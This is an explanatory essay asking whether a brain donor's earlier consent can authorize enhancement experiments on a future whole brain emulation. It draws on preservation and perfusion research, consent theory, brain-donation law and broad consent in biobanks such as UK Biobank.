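# Can a Brain Donor's Consent Before Scanning Authorize Experiments on the Emulation?

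## What is being asked, and what consent does

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for reproducing a particular brain as a running computer program. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist, defined it in 2014 as scanning the structure of a brain in detail, constructing a software model of its physiology, and running the model on suitable hardware. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) uses this definition. If the model is faithful enough, its internal causal structure will be "essentially the same as the original brain", and it should also have the brain's higher functions.

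A brain emulation would begin with a scan of somebody's brain, and current methods for mapping a brain down to its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) destroy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices, typically with an electron microscope. The donor therefore has to consent while alive, possibly decades before the emulation exists. The emulation would be a running model that might think, remember and feel as the donor did. Researchers may then want to run enhancement experiments on it, changing something in the model to see whether its memory, speed, attention, mood or motivation improves. The question is whether the donor's earlier consent can authorize those experiments, and what the donor would have had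 to know when giving it.

### The technology in late 2026

No emulation of a human brain exists. Zanichelli and colleagues, who reviewed the work on five species, use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. They call a model that gets the outputs right in some other way a simulation, and give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely make up an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

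Research on the fruit fly shows roughly how far brain emulation has come. In October 2024, an international team published a complete map of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections, according to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* Models built on the fly's wiring correctly predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, but they are still crude. The whole-brain model discussed in the essay *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* had no body and used "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold.

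The largest volume of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, proofreaders had fully checked 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests with simplified biology, and they could not reproduce any one person's wiring because nobody has mapped all the synapses in a human brain. A further obstacle, especially for dead donors, is that neuroscientists cannot yet reliably work out how a circuit behaves from its structure alone, and a preserved brain has no activity to record. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

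Preservation is further along than emulation. The American company Nectome uses chemical fixatives to lock the brain's proteins in place, then a cryoprotectant to allow cold storage without ice damage. Its preprint *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026) describes whole pig brains that remained "connectomically traceable", meaning that an investigator could follow each synapse back to its parent neurons. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and it demonstrates only that structure was preserved. No one knows whether memories could be recovered from such a brain. According to the preprint, the blood washout has to begin within about 14 minutes after the heart stops. Nectome's founder, in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, puts the limit at 12 minutes. He also describes the company's best human result, the brain of a 46-year-old man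 who had donated his body to research. Perfusion began some 90 minutes after his death, and the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who reviewed the images, did not think the tissue was traceable.

The window is too short to wait for a natural death and then begin, so the founder concluded that donors would need medically assisted dying, with the preservation team standing ready. A donor who wants a traceable brain would therefore also have to decide how they die, which is a lot for one consent process to cover. Nectome seems to have recognized early that consent would be difficult. It recruited Sandberg to identify the ethical issues, including how to ensure informed consent from future customers, according to a press report that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted as *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*.

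### How consent changes what others may do

Consent removes a duty that someone owed to the person consenting. A surgeon, for example, owes other people a duty not to cut them open, and commits an assault by doing so to a stranger in the street. A patient who agrees to an operation releases the surgeon from that duty, so the same cut does not wrong the patient.

People can therefore release others only from duties owed to themselves. A patient's consent, however sincere, cannot release a surgeon from duties to another patient. Parents do sign for their children, but they do so as proxies, deciding for someone who cannot consent, and not by waiving a claim of their own. Proxies work under tighter rules than people deciding for themselves. A parent may agree to a painful and pointless experiment on their own arm, for example, but not on their child's.

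Consent also has a scope. Someone who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to lose an ovary, even if the surgeon, incision and anaesthetic are the same. Consent doesn't have to cover every detail of a procedure, and how closely the description must match the act is disputed, but an act of a different kind, with different stakes, needs separate consent.

Consent normally lasts only until the person withdraws it. A volunteer in a drug trial may leave halfway through without giving a reason. Withdrawal cannot undo a dose already taken, but it restores the researchers' duty not to give any more. But a dead donor can no longer change her mind, so her consent stays as she left it, and nobody can tell whether she would still agree.

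The release takes effect only if four conditions hold. The person must have capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate the decision at hand. They must receive the information that bears on it. They must also understand that information, since a frightened or hopeful listener can misunderstand even a clear explanation. And they must decide voluntarily, free of coercion and manipulation. If one of these conditions fails badly enough, the duty remains in force even though the person signed. For emulation, the information condition looks hardest to meet, because nobody can describe to a donor today an experiment that someone will devise in 25 years.

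Ethics approval often accompanies consent and gets mistaken for it. A research ethics committee judges whether a study is worth doing, whether its risks are acceptable and whether its consent procedure is sound. The committee does not hold the participant's claims, so it cannot waive them. It may sometimes allow a low-risk study to go ahead without consent, but the study then needs some other justification. Researchers routinely treat approval and consent as separate. In *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a case report on a woman who died by assisted suicide, the pathologists took a small sample from her brain "according to the approved protocol and informed consent", and the study needed both.

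A gift of property permanently transfers a thing to a new owner, who may then do with it whatever an owner may do, whereas a person who consents keeps their claims and permits certain acts. *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue* reports that, besides human tissue, the brain bank received the bodies of two dogs "with signed owner consent for research use". Although the paper calls this consent, the dogs gave no permission. Their owners gave away animals that the law treats as property. The difference is easy to miss with a human body, because the person who signs is also the person whose brain is donated. It would matter a great deal if what was donated later turned out to be a person.

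### Ruth's signature and the three acts

Suppose Ruth, who is 71 and mentally competent, signs a form that reads, "I give my brain for any research an ethics committee approves, including research on models made from it." She dies, and a laboratory scans her brain. Twenty-five years later, researchers start an emulation from the scan.

The form mixes everything the last few paragraphs separated. "I give" is the language of property, and "for any research" is a very wide permission. A committee must approve the research, but this may protect less than Ruth supposes. The brain bank that received the dogs works under an exemption, because a review board decided that its protocols did not need the usual oversight. A committee that treats Ruth's scan as data from a dead woman might likewise conclude that it has little to review. Ruth may well have taken "models" to mean a three-dimensional atlas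 of her cortex, but the word could also cover a wiring diagram, a simulation of one small circuit or a running mind.

Between her signature and any experiment lie three acts: scanning the brain, starting the emulation, and experimenting on it.

Scanning acts on a dead body, and the claims at stake are mainly Ruth's own, so her consent works here roughly as it does anywhere else. Laboratories already scan donated brains without emulating them. *Evolution of hierarchical phase-contrast tomography on the European Synchrotron beamlines* reports X-ray imaging of the whole brain of a 63-year-old man who had left his body to the anatomy department in Grenoble, by "a voluntary act of free consent". The images were far too coarse for emulation, so his consent only had to cover the imaging.

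Before starting an emulation, engineers would have to decide how long to spend correcting the reconstruction, how many compartments to give each model neuron, and how small a time step to compute (Linssen and Koene, 2025, *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*). All of these choices matter. Linssen and Koene point out, for example, that if the reconstruction misses synapses that hold memories, the emulation could wake with something like amnesia. One scan could yield several variants at different costs, and Ruth chose none of them. The emulation can't choose either, because, as Chomanski observes, before its creation it "is not able to either accept or reject being created".

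An experiment acts on an emulation that is already running, and that emulation may be someone who would rather be left alone. Chomanski quotes Sandberg, who says that anybody with access to the system can erase or change the emulation's mental states, or copy it without its noticing.

Ruth's signature might authorize the scan but not the experiment. If the emulation has claims of its own, Ruth could not waive them, because they were never hers. If the emulation is Ruth herself, which is a large question, the claims are hers, but the ordinary limits on consent still apply. One vague word about models may not cover changes to her mind, and she now exists again and can withdraw her consent.

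A donor who wants to be emulated has not necessarily agreed to experiments on the emulation. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, argues for preservation as a medical option and describes a fictional patient who learns in 2030 that he has Alzheimer's disease, has his brain preserved in 2032 and wakes as an emulation in a robotic body in 2098. He agrees because he hopes to go on living. Nectome's announcement, *Less Dead*, similarly offers its method "for the purpose of future revival". Someone who agrees for that reason consents to the scan and to having the emulation started, but not to having different versions of themselves tried out.

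### Three experiments on the emulation

The researchers who started Ruth's emulation propose three enhancement experiments.

In Experiment A, researchers increase the emulation's working memory for one hour and then undo the change. Working memory is the short-term store that holds a telephone number while one dials it. Linssen and Koene mention a common variant of the COMT gene that is associated with better working memory. The gene's enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and more available dopamine is associated with better performance. In an emulation detailed enough to include that enzyme, researchers could conceivably turn its activity down and, an hour later, back up. Undoing the change means restoring that setting. Restoring the whole emulation from a copy saved beforehand would be a different act, because it would also delete whatever the emulation experienced and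 thought during the hour.

Experiment B lowers the boredom and distress that the emulation feels at repetitive work. The procedure is painless, and the emulation may report afterwards that it feels better. But the change is permanent, it alters what bothers the emulation, and whoever wants the repetitive work done could easily benefit most. It may also weaken the reaction that would have led the emulation to complain.

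Experiment C starts 100 copies of the emulation with different settings, keeps the one that performs best and deletes the other 99. Some of the settings will presumably be bad, and the researchers will find out which by running them. Sandberg raised this sort of case early on. According to the news summary *Can software suffer?* (2014), he asked in his paper what status several parallel emulations would have, and what happens if someone "kills" one and leaves the others running.

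Whether A, B or C can wrong anyone depends on whether the emulation is conscious, which Sandberg himself treats as an open question. His programme assumes physicalism, functionalism (the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in any material) and that minds do not need living tissue. Tyler Bancroft argued in 2013, in a passage that Chomanski reproduces, that brain cells obey the laws of physics, that a computer can therefore calculate their activity to any desired precision, and that we must therefore take the possibility of conscious simulations seriously. This argument does not show that calculating a brain's activity would produce a mind, since a computer can also calculate a rainstorm without making anything wet. Functionalism would supply the missing step by implying that a simulation with the right causal structure has a mind, which is why the philosopher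 Eric Mandelbaum (2022) attacks it on this point.

Mandelbaum suggests, in Chomanski's summary, that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, and that the brain's specific hardware might be essential to it. The first claim would make a conscious emulation harder to achieve but perhaps not impossible, because a model built below the level of the neuron could include those conversions. The second would rule one out, since no program is made of neurons. The fly models cannot settle whether an emulation would be conscious, because they predict how circuits respond, and even perfect predictions of that kind would be compatible with either answer.

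Chomanski does not try to settle the dispute, but considers success likely enough to deserve serious ethical thought. That chance is also enough to make Ruth's form a problem. If Mandelbaum is right, the experiments wrong nobody inside the machine, and the only remaining issue is the use of a dead woman's data. If the emulation may be conscious, the researchers may be about to alter someone's mind, or delete it 99 times, relying on a sentence Ruth signed before any of them had thought of the experiment.

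## Donating a brain for research after death

Brain donation is an established practice, and Ruth's form resembles the documents that brain banks use. The rules on who may sign, how a donor can withdraw and what researchers may do all assume that the donated brain will stay dead.

### Who signs

A donor usually registers with a brain bank, a laboratory that stores brain tissue and sends samples to researchers, or joins a study that collects its participants' brains. In both cases the donor fills out a consent form, which, according to the Allen Institute's *Brain donation*, "explains how your brain will be used and how your identity will be protected". A bank can explain the use only in general terms because it may keep tissue for decades and supply laboratories that haven't yet planned their studies. Its form therefore tends to name a purpose, such as research into brain disease, without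 specifying the projects. Staff collect the brain after death, ideally within 12 hours, and the body then goes to the funeral home.

An ordinary organ donor card doesn't authorize donating a brain for research. The Brain Donor Project (2022), a US charity that helps people register, told one questioner that ticking "yes" to organ donation at the motor vehicle office does not cover the brain. Under the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 2006, a model statute that most US states have adopted in some version, a gift made by a document that says only "organ donor" can be used for transplantation and therapy but not for research.

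A donor often does not need to have signed anything. The Brain Donor Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes registration as preferable but not required, because the next of kin can give the final consent immediately after the death. The DNA Learning Center's *Brain Banks and Ethics* likewise describes the legal next of kin as the person "who represents the donor". Some of the brains in today's banks may therefore have come from people who never decided to donate them and so left no prior consent to interpret.

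Relatives matter even when the donor has signed. Under the model act, they cannot overrule the donor's gift, but someone has to tell the bank about the death within hours. In *Bridging minds*, Inoue, Obata and colleagues (2025) surveyed people registered with a Tokyo brain bank and identified family cooperation as critical to fulfilling the donor's wishes. The US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS) advises donors to talk to their families early for much the same reason, in *Consider Donating Your Brain for Neurological Disease Research*.

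Donors can easily withdraw while they are alive. The model act lets a donor sign a revocation or destroy the document with the intent to revoke it. A donor who is terminally ill or injured can revoke it by telling two adults, at least one of them disinterested. The UK's Human Tissue Act 2004 gives effect to whatever decision was "in force immediately before he died". Neither statute lets relatives revoke the decision after the donor's death.

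### The law on research with the dead

The US federal rules on research with people, in 45 CFR 46.102, define a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator obtains information or biospecimens. The rules therefore do not require consent or committee review for a study of a dead person's brain.

Gift and tissue laws govern brain donation instead. The model act defines an anatomical gift as a donation of "all or part of a human body", taking effect after the donor's death, for transplantation, therapy, research or education. Once the part passes to the recipient, the recipient's rights over it are superior to everyone else's. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act makes it an offence to store or use a dead person's tissue for research without "appropriate consent". This consent comes from the donor or, if the donor made no decision, from a representative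 or close relative. Scotland has a separate act, which uses the word "authorisation".

These statutes treat the donor's decision as a decision about a thing. English common law recognises no property in a corpse, except for body parts that somebody has altered by skilled work, such as anatomical specimens. That exception could strengthen a laboratory's claim to a brain it had preserved and sliced, but it doesn't protect anyone the laboratory might later create from that brain.

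None of these texts provides for tissue that regains function or for a model that might have a mind. A scan may not count as tissue, because the Human Tissue Act applies to material that consists of or includes human cells, and a computer file has none. US health privacy rules protect a dead person's identifiable records for 50 years, but they bind only healthcare providers, insurers and certain contractors. They also let researchers use the records of the dead without permission if the researchers give certain assurances. An emulation isn't obviously "a living individual". A laboratory holding Ruth's scan could probably start an emulation and alter its memory without breaching any of these rules.

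International research ethics guidelines say little about research after death. Inoue and colleagues point out that the World Medical Association's Declarations of Helsinki and Taipei do not mention it. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences cover it briefly, stating that the principles for protecting living subjects should also apply to research on the dead.

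Some universities have gone further on their own initiative. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The allure and dangers of experimenting with brain dead bodies* describes a committee that the transplant surgeon Thomas Starzl and his colleagues set up to oversee research on the recently dead. It worked much like an ordinary ethics committee and required advance consent from the person who was going to die or from the next of kin. Whoever consented had to understand the scope of the study. In IRB Advisor's *Bioengineered Organ Research on the Recently Deceased*, the bioethicist Brendan Parent prefers the term "surrogate or informed authorization" for what families give, because "consent" implies something more specific. He also stresses that such research will not affect living people. That reassurance is reasonable for a transplant experiment on a dead body, but it would mean little if the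 research could produce a conscious emulation.

### What donors know and want

Evidence suggests that many potential donors don't understand even the ordinary brain donation procedure. The law matters less if donors understand what kinds of research their brains might be used for.

*Attitude and concerns of healthy individuals regarding post-mortem brain donation* (Cattaneo, Urakcheeva and colleagues, 2023) reports on 12 focus groups held in Milan, Turin, Rome and Naples between June 2018 and February 2019. The 103 participants were aged 49 to 91. Seventy were twins from a national registry, and most of the others were people the twins had brought in, so the sample does not represent Italy. Focus groups also cannot measure how common a view is, but these show what people imagine when the subject is raised without much preparation. Participants knew little about brain donation, and several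 wondered whether surgeons would transplant the tissue or take it from living people. Many doubted that doctors could reliably establish brain death, and one said they were terrified of an "apparent death".

Many participants also identified the brain with the self. "The brain is me," one said, and another placed the soul there, although a third was certain the soul was somewhere else. A participant who was thinking of transplantation would have refused to donate if the recipient "has part of my brain, knows part of my life, remembers my past". Cattaneo and colleagues class this as a misconception, and it certainly is one about brain banking. But this participant's reason for refusing is a fairly accurate description of what an emulation is supposed to do.

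Registered donors are better informed, and their motives are easier to identify. Inoue and colleagues wrote to all 88 people on the Tokyo register and received 52 replies, 11 of them completed by someone else on the registrant's behalf. The respondents' average age was 79.5. They could choose several reasons for registering. Forty-five chose contributing to medical care and the understanding of disease, 43 chose being useful after death, and 11 chose getting a final diagnosis. Several wanted specific examples of how researchers use the donations, and one wanted to know "how brains are disposed of after they have served their purpose in research". The respondent who asked about disposal assumed that the brain would eventually stop being useful.

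*Understanding the value of brain donation for research* (Griffin, Bowen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 studies, 15 qualitative and 25 quantitative, covering donors, relatives and clinicians. The samples varied widely. One UK study covered 185 patients and relatives dealing with a brain haemorrhage, while an American study covered centenarians, of whom 66 had agreed to donate and 145 had declined. People saw benefits in helping future generations and science, avoiding waste, improving treatments and giving the family some consolation. They worried about religious objections, disfigurement, distress at the time of the autopsy and quarrels among relatives.

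None of these themes concerns what researchers might later make from the tissue. Donors may still care about that, since people seldom raise a possibility that nobody has described to them. The measurements are also weak. Griffin and colleagues judged that at least 23 of the 25 quantitative studies lacked objective, standard measures. Still, the same motives for helping patients recur across countries and diseases. A donor with these motives has a reason to welcome much unforeseen research, though not necessarily research that brings part of the donor back.

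### Bexorg and restored function

Bexorg, a company in New Haven, Connecticut, already restores circulation and metabolism in whole donated human brains after death and uses them to test drugs, which most donors would probably not expect. Two Yale researchers, Zvonimir Vrselja and Nenad Sestan, founded the company in 2021.

The method comes from an experiment on pigs that Vrselja, Sestan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019 as *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem*. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* explains how it worked. The researchers isolated each brain with its blood supply and connected the carotid arteries to a pump that imitated a heartbeat. The pump circulated a cell-free, haemoglobin-based fluid that carried oxygen and contained agents to limit cell death. Starting four hours after death,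 the system, called BrainEx, maintained circulation and some cellular functions for up to six hours. According to *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, the team monitored electrical activity across the whole brain throughout, and also found synaptic activity in a small number of neurons examined in a dish, which showed that at least some cells could still signal.

The neuroscientist Pierre-Marie Lledo, in *Neither alive nor dead*, describes how surgeons suture plastic stubs into the blood vessels of a human brain and connect it to an artificial lung and kidney. Researchers administer a drug, take biopsies, and record how the cells and proteins respond. After about 24 hours, they slice the brain for further study. The company hopes to extend this period to two weeks.

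Lledo puts the number of brains in the hundreds. Joseph Meaney, a Catholic bioethicist who wants the work stopped, puts it at over 700 in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Dignitas Cerebri* (2026) and reports that Bexorg is preparing to handle 1,600 a year. Bexorg (2025) claimed "hundreds of whole-brain experiments" over 18 months when it announced its latest funding.

The company's assurance that nobody is being harmed depends on keeping the brains electrically silent. Bexorg's website states that the fluid "prevents all neuronal firing", which the company says it has confirmed with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It concludes that the brains are "not thinking or feeling". Meaney identifies the anaesthetic as propofol. Lledo writes in one place that the anaesthetic reduces electrical activity and in another, about the pig brains, that the drug eliminates it.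 The difference matters because he considers electrical discharges necessary for any consciousness, so on his view only complete silence would rule it out.

Bexorg says that all its human brains were donated "with full consent", but doesn't specify whether the donor or a relative agreed, or whether anyone told them that the brain would regain some of its functions. The brains arrive through the organisations that collect organs for transplantation, and families do not always hear much detail from such intermediaries. A guide from LifeNet Health, a tissue organisation, sets out several levels of description for research projects, and the one for potential donor families has the least medical and technical detail. This is sensible when the details are about proteins, but a family does not need a technical background to care whether the brain will be metabolically active again.

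Ordinary consent to donation might cover this work because it serves the donor's purpose. Most donors want to help cure brain diseases, and Bexorg has a grant from the Michael J. Fox Foundation to look for markers of drug response in brains donated by people with Parkinson's disease. A perfused brain whose neurons never fire could also be seen as a larger version of the living tissue that neuroscientists already keep in dishes.

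That argument leaves out what donors think they are giving. People who fear an apparent death, or who say their brain is who they are, have an obvious interest in knowing that a machine will restart the brain's metabolism. The Italian groups met before the pig paper came out, so this is an inference about how they would have reacted. But the restart is easy to describe, and knowing about it could well change a donor's answer. A form that mentions only "research", without a conversation, is therefore a poor basis for perfusion. A donor who has heard a plain description and agreed can authorize it, provided the brain stays silent.

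Meaney would reject even that. He accepts dissection with proper consent, but holds that there is "no scenario" in which people can ethically agree to have their brains removed and partially revived. He extends Catholic teaching against brain transplantation to keeping a brain alive on its own, and draws a comparison with patients in a deep coma, who are unconscious but still alive. The extension is doubtful, since a perfused brain doesn't enter anyone else's body, and the comparison holds only if the donor is in some sense still alive, which Bexorg denies. But it has become less clear where doctors should draw the line between life and death. An article in Scientific American suggested that techniques like BrainEx could make some patients with brains damaged by lack of oxygen candidates for resuscitation instead of organ donation.

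A brain that regained electrical activity would be a much harder case, and researchers have a reason to want one. Lledo notes that they cannot use an electrically silent brain to test whether a drug is likely to cause epileptic seizures. A brain can be electrically active outside the body. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes pig brains that researchers perfused with a blood-based fluid, in some cases with a liver in the circuit, and its title reports electrical activity in the cortex. If a laboratory let a donated human brain become active in this way, consent to research on silent tissue would not cover the experiment, because the brain might then feel something.

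Bexorg is also using its experiments to build a computer model, NeuroLens, which Lledo calls a "virtual brain". He reports that the company trains it on physiological readings, donors' medical records, and protein and microscope data, so that researchers might one day try a drug on the model before using a physical brain. His remark that the brains will live on in it in an immortal form is a figure of speech. NeuroLens pools measurements from many donors to predict how tissue responds, and nothing in his description suggests that it reproduces any one donor's wiring or memories. Donors have good reason to care about how their medical records are used, but the model is not an emulation of any of them. If a bank told Ruth that researchers might make "models" from her brain, she might naturally picture something like NeuroLens.

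### What Ruth's gift covers

Ruth gave her brain "for any research an ethics committee approves, including research on models made from it". This plausibly covers the scan. Brain banks already supply research of this type. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia* describes better preservation as necessary for connectomics, the mapping of synaptic connections, and for brain preservation that aims to keep the structures encoding memory and identity. Ruth agreed to models of her brain, so she could hardly object to the measurements needed to build them. A detailed enough scan might expose her memories, which is a serious privacy problem, but strict limits on who may read the file would partly address it.

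The form has gaps even for the scan. Ruth made committee approval a condition of her gift, but US rules don't require any committee to review research on the dead. A ruling that the project needs no review would not meet her condition, so the laboratory should seek approval even if the law doesn't require it. The preservation Nectome describes also has to begin within minutes of death, so a bank that collects a brain within 12 hours would be far too late. If the team needs to prepare Ruth before she dies, it will be acting on a living patient, and a gift that takes effect at death cannot authorize that.

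The form's wording is not enough to authorize starting the emulation. The best argument that it is enough takes the words literally. Researchers usually study a computer model by running it, and Ruth agreed to research on models. This argument seems right for a model of one small circuit in her visual cortex. She also wrote "any research", and some donors do accept uses they can't foresee. One of the Italian participants thought that people should contribute "even if we don't even know in what exact way" the research will be useful.

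But a donor who is content not to know how their brain will help may still object to not knowing whether it will wake up. Another Italian participant described donation as "the last act of my life", and most of the motives donors give make sense only if their lives end there. If the emulation is conscious, either Ruth's life has resumed or someone else's has begun with her memories, and neither possibility is on her form. Bexorg's work is tolerable because its researchers can suppress neural firing and still measure how cells process a drug. An emulation can't have that safeguard, because it isn't running if its simulated neurons never fire.

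The law of gifts can make the laboratory's claim to Ruth's brain stronger than anyone else's, but it doesn't give the laboratory a claim over a person who might come from the tissue. Her daughter can't provide the authorization missing from the form either, because the next of kin's legal role is to decide what happens to Ruth's remains, and an emulation that can think is not part of them. With only this form, the laboratory may scan the brain and run models of parts of it that are too limited to have a mind, but it needs further authorization before it starts an emulation of the whole brain.

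## Broad consent to research not yet planned

A laboratory that wanted to go beyond the scan could reply that people often consent to unforeseen research. Biobanks, which store samples and health data that researchers can apply to use, depend on this kind of consent, known as broad consent. Half a million people gave it to UK Biobank alone, and American and European regulators accept it. If a donor can agree to research on her blood that nobody has planned yet, perhaps Ruth could agree in the same way to research on her emulation.

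### Kinds of consent

In broad consent, a donor agrees once to a described range of future research, under stated limits and ethics review. A committee usually checks each new application against the terms of the consent (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025, *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*).

Suppose a woman gives blood to a biobank, and twelve years later a team wants to use it to study memory loss. Under specific consent, which covers one described study, the team must ask her for new consent. Under broad consent, the team may proceed if her form covered, say, research on diseases of ageing and a committee agrees that the study fits that description. Under blanket consent, the team may use the blood for any study. Tiered consent would have let her choose categories of research when she signed, perhaps cancer and dementia but not psychiatric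 genetics. Under dynamic consent, she receives a message about the study, usually through a website, and can accept, refuse or change her standing preferences.

These models overlap in practice. Barnes, Aboy and colleagues treat dynamic consent as a technology that could implement any of the other models (*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, 2024), while Bruns and Winkler use the term only for a model in which the donor decides about every study (*Dynamic consent*, 2024).

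For Ruth, the important difference is between broad and blanket consent. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen et al., 2025) describes broad consent as typically excluding some types of research and adding safeguards such as committee review and a right to withdraw. Ruth's form provides for committee review, but it permits "any research" without specifying a range, so it is closer to blanket consent. A brain bank could easily have given her a proper broad consent form, which might have authorized more.

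### What a reasonable person would expect

Section 46.116 in title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets broad consent replace ordinary informed consent, but only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information and biological samples. The consent form has to describe the foreseeable risks and the kinds of institutions that may use the material, and it may let those institutions keep the material indefinitely. If donors won't be told about individual studies, the form must say so and state that they might have refused some of those studies.

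The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the form to describe future research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the kinds of study researchers later do. A form worded broadly enough to include a study can still fail this requirement, either because it is so general that readers expect nothing in particular or because its examples lead them to expect too little. The reasonable person is presumably someone reading the form when the donor does. Even if everybody knows by the time researchers start Ruth's emulation that laboratories run models of the dead, that wouldn't show what a reader of her form would have expected decades earlier.

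A separate provision requires investigators to supply the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. A form that mentioned emulation but not that the emulation might be conscious could meet the first requirement and fail this one, because readers would expect the research but lack a fact they would have wanted.

In *Recommendations for Broad Consent Guidance* (2017), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which advises the US health secretary, advised institutions to give examples of possible research, especially controversial research such as the creation of cell lines. It advised against attempting a complete list, which would inevitably leave things out and might mislead. It also thought that a review committee should ideally check that a study would not be "fundamentally shocking" to the people who had given broad consent, though the regulations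 don't require this.

These rules protect living people, so they would not bind a laboratory that held Ruth's scan, but their test is still a sensible way to read her form. Someone who read the form when she did would expect laboratories to study disease in her tissue and perhaps to build computer models of it. The form would give them no reason to expect that researchers might alter a possibly conscious copy of her to improve its memory for telephone numbers, let alone to make it mind dull work less.

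International guidelines accept broad consent on similar conditions. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences considers it acceptable only with proper governance. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei (WMA, 2016) treats consent to "multiple and indefinite uses" as valid only if donors know, among other things, the biobank's purpose, risks and governance. An ethics committee must then approve the use of the material and check whether the original consent covers it. The declaration counts samples from the dead as biological material but has no separate rules for them.

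The 2024 version of the WMA's Declaration of Helsinki, which covers medical research with people, requires consent for foreseeable secondary uses and refers biobanks to the Declaration of Taipei for other uses. Espí (2025), in *Ethics in Data-driven Research*, notes that earlier versions of Helsinki did not refer to Taipei. The WMA has since been revising Taipei and scheduled an expert meeting on the revision for June 2026, according to the health forum HIFA.

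In the European Union, Recital 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an explanatory passage attached to the law, supports consent to certain areas of research when scientists can't yet state the exact purpose. The European Data Protection Board, whose job is to make sure the law is applied consistently, does not extend this to "any kind of—unspecified—future research purposes", in a passage that Rothstein and colleagues quote. Ruth's "any research" looks very much like what the Board rejected, although the GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data either.

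### The argument for broad consent

The case for asking donors only once has five premises:

1. Research on stored samples and data carries small risks, and these mostly concern privacy.
2. A sample has no feelings or interests, so nothing researchers do to it can harm it.
3. An ethics committee reviews each new use.
4. Donors can withdraw whenever they like.
5. Contacting every donor about every study would be very expensive and would hold up useful research.

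If all this is true, a donor gives up little by deciding once. The stakes are low enough that she doesn't need the details, the committee and the right to withdraw protect her against abuse, and avoiding the burden of asking again is a reason in favor of the arrangement. Bruns and Winkler explain that the risks are small because research on samples and data does not involve the donor directly, so it poses no direct risk to her health or well-being. The main danger is that somebody identifies her and learns something private, and identification is hard to rule out with genetic data.

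Critics object that nobody can give informed consent to a study that doesn't exist yet. Defenders reply that donors consent to a framework for certain types of research, which they can understand without knowing every study it will allow. Bruns and Winkler add that if broad consent were too uninformed to count, researchers would have to turn away donors who wanted to give it. In a German study they cite, most cancer patients preferred broad consent to being asked about each study. A biobank could tell donors about every project so that they could withdraw if they disliked one, without having to approve each in advance.

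I find no fault with this reply for blood samples, but it depends on the stakes.

A donor who accepts a framework accepts any study it may permit. When the worst outcome is a leak of her medical history, she can sensibly do this without knowing what the studies will be, because she knows roughly how badly they could go. Without that knowledge, she doesn't know what she is risking.

A donor's views may also change after signing. Rothstein and colleagues imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives researchers unlimited access to future medical records, which later document mental illness or domestic violence. The donor is free to withdraw but has probably forgotten signing the consent. Rothstein and colleagues therefore propose that consent should cover new records only for a fixed period, such as five years, after which the biobank would have to ask again.

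That proposal also addresses the complaint that broad consent puts researchers' convenience ahead of donors' rights, since electronic messages have made asking again much easier. But Barnes and colleagues warn that frequent requests can tire people until they agree without much thought. Both points seem right, and together they favour asking occasionally.

### UK Biobank and the insurers

UK Biobank recruited participants aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. They gave samples and allowed access to their medical records for "health-related research purposes", even after incapacity or death. The information leaflet mentioned commercial companies "looking for new treatments". *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) describes how insurance firms and consumer genetics companies, including 23andMe, also obtained access.

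The Observer's report in November 2023 that the insurers had been given access caused a public outcry. UK Biobank replied that participants had agreed to health research in the public interest by all types of academic and commercial organisations. It had promised in the leaflet that insurers would not receive "any individual's information". Many people seem to have taken this to mean that insurers would get no data at all, but the promise covered only data that identified a participant. UK Biobank could have foreseen the misunderstanding, because several people had raised concerns about insurance research when it consulted the public on its ethics framework.

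Other uses emerged only after approval. One researcher obtained data in 2015 to study the genetics of traits including height and cognitive ability, and later co-founded a company that screens embryos, now only for disease risk. Another approved user, Heliospect Genomics, reportedly claimed that its methods could add "more than six IQ points". Barn considers this contrary to the public interest, but concedes that closer ethical review might not have prevented it, because committees can't easily anticipate objectionable later uses when they approve a project.

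These uses may still have been lawful, because UK Biobank asks for consent to take part but relies on legitimate interests and the public interest as its legal basis for processing the data. Barn argues that the consent was morally defective, because people who agree to research described in terms of treatment have not agreed to risk analysis by insurers. She did not interview participants, and infers what they understood mainly from the documents. Her inference is still reasonable for the insurers, since the leaflet's one sentence about them would have led most readers to expect no such analysis.

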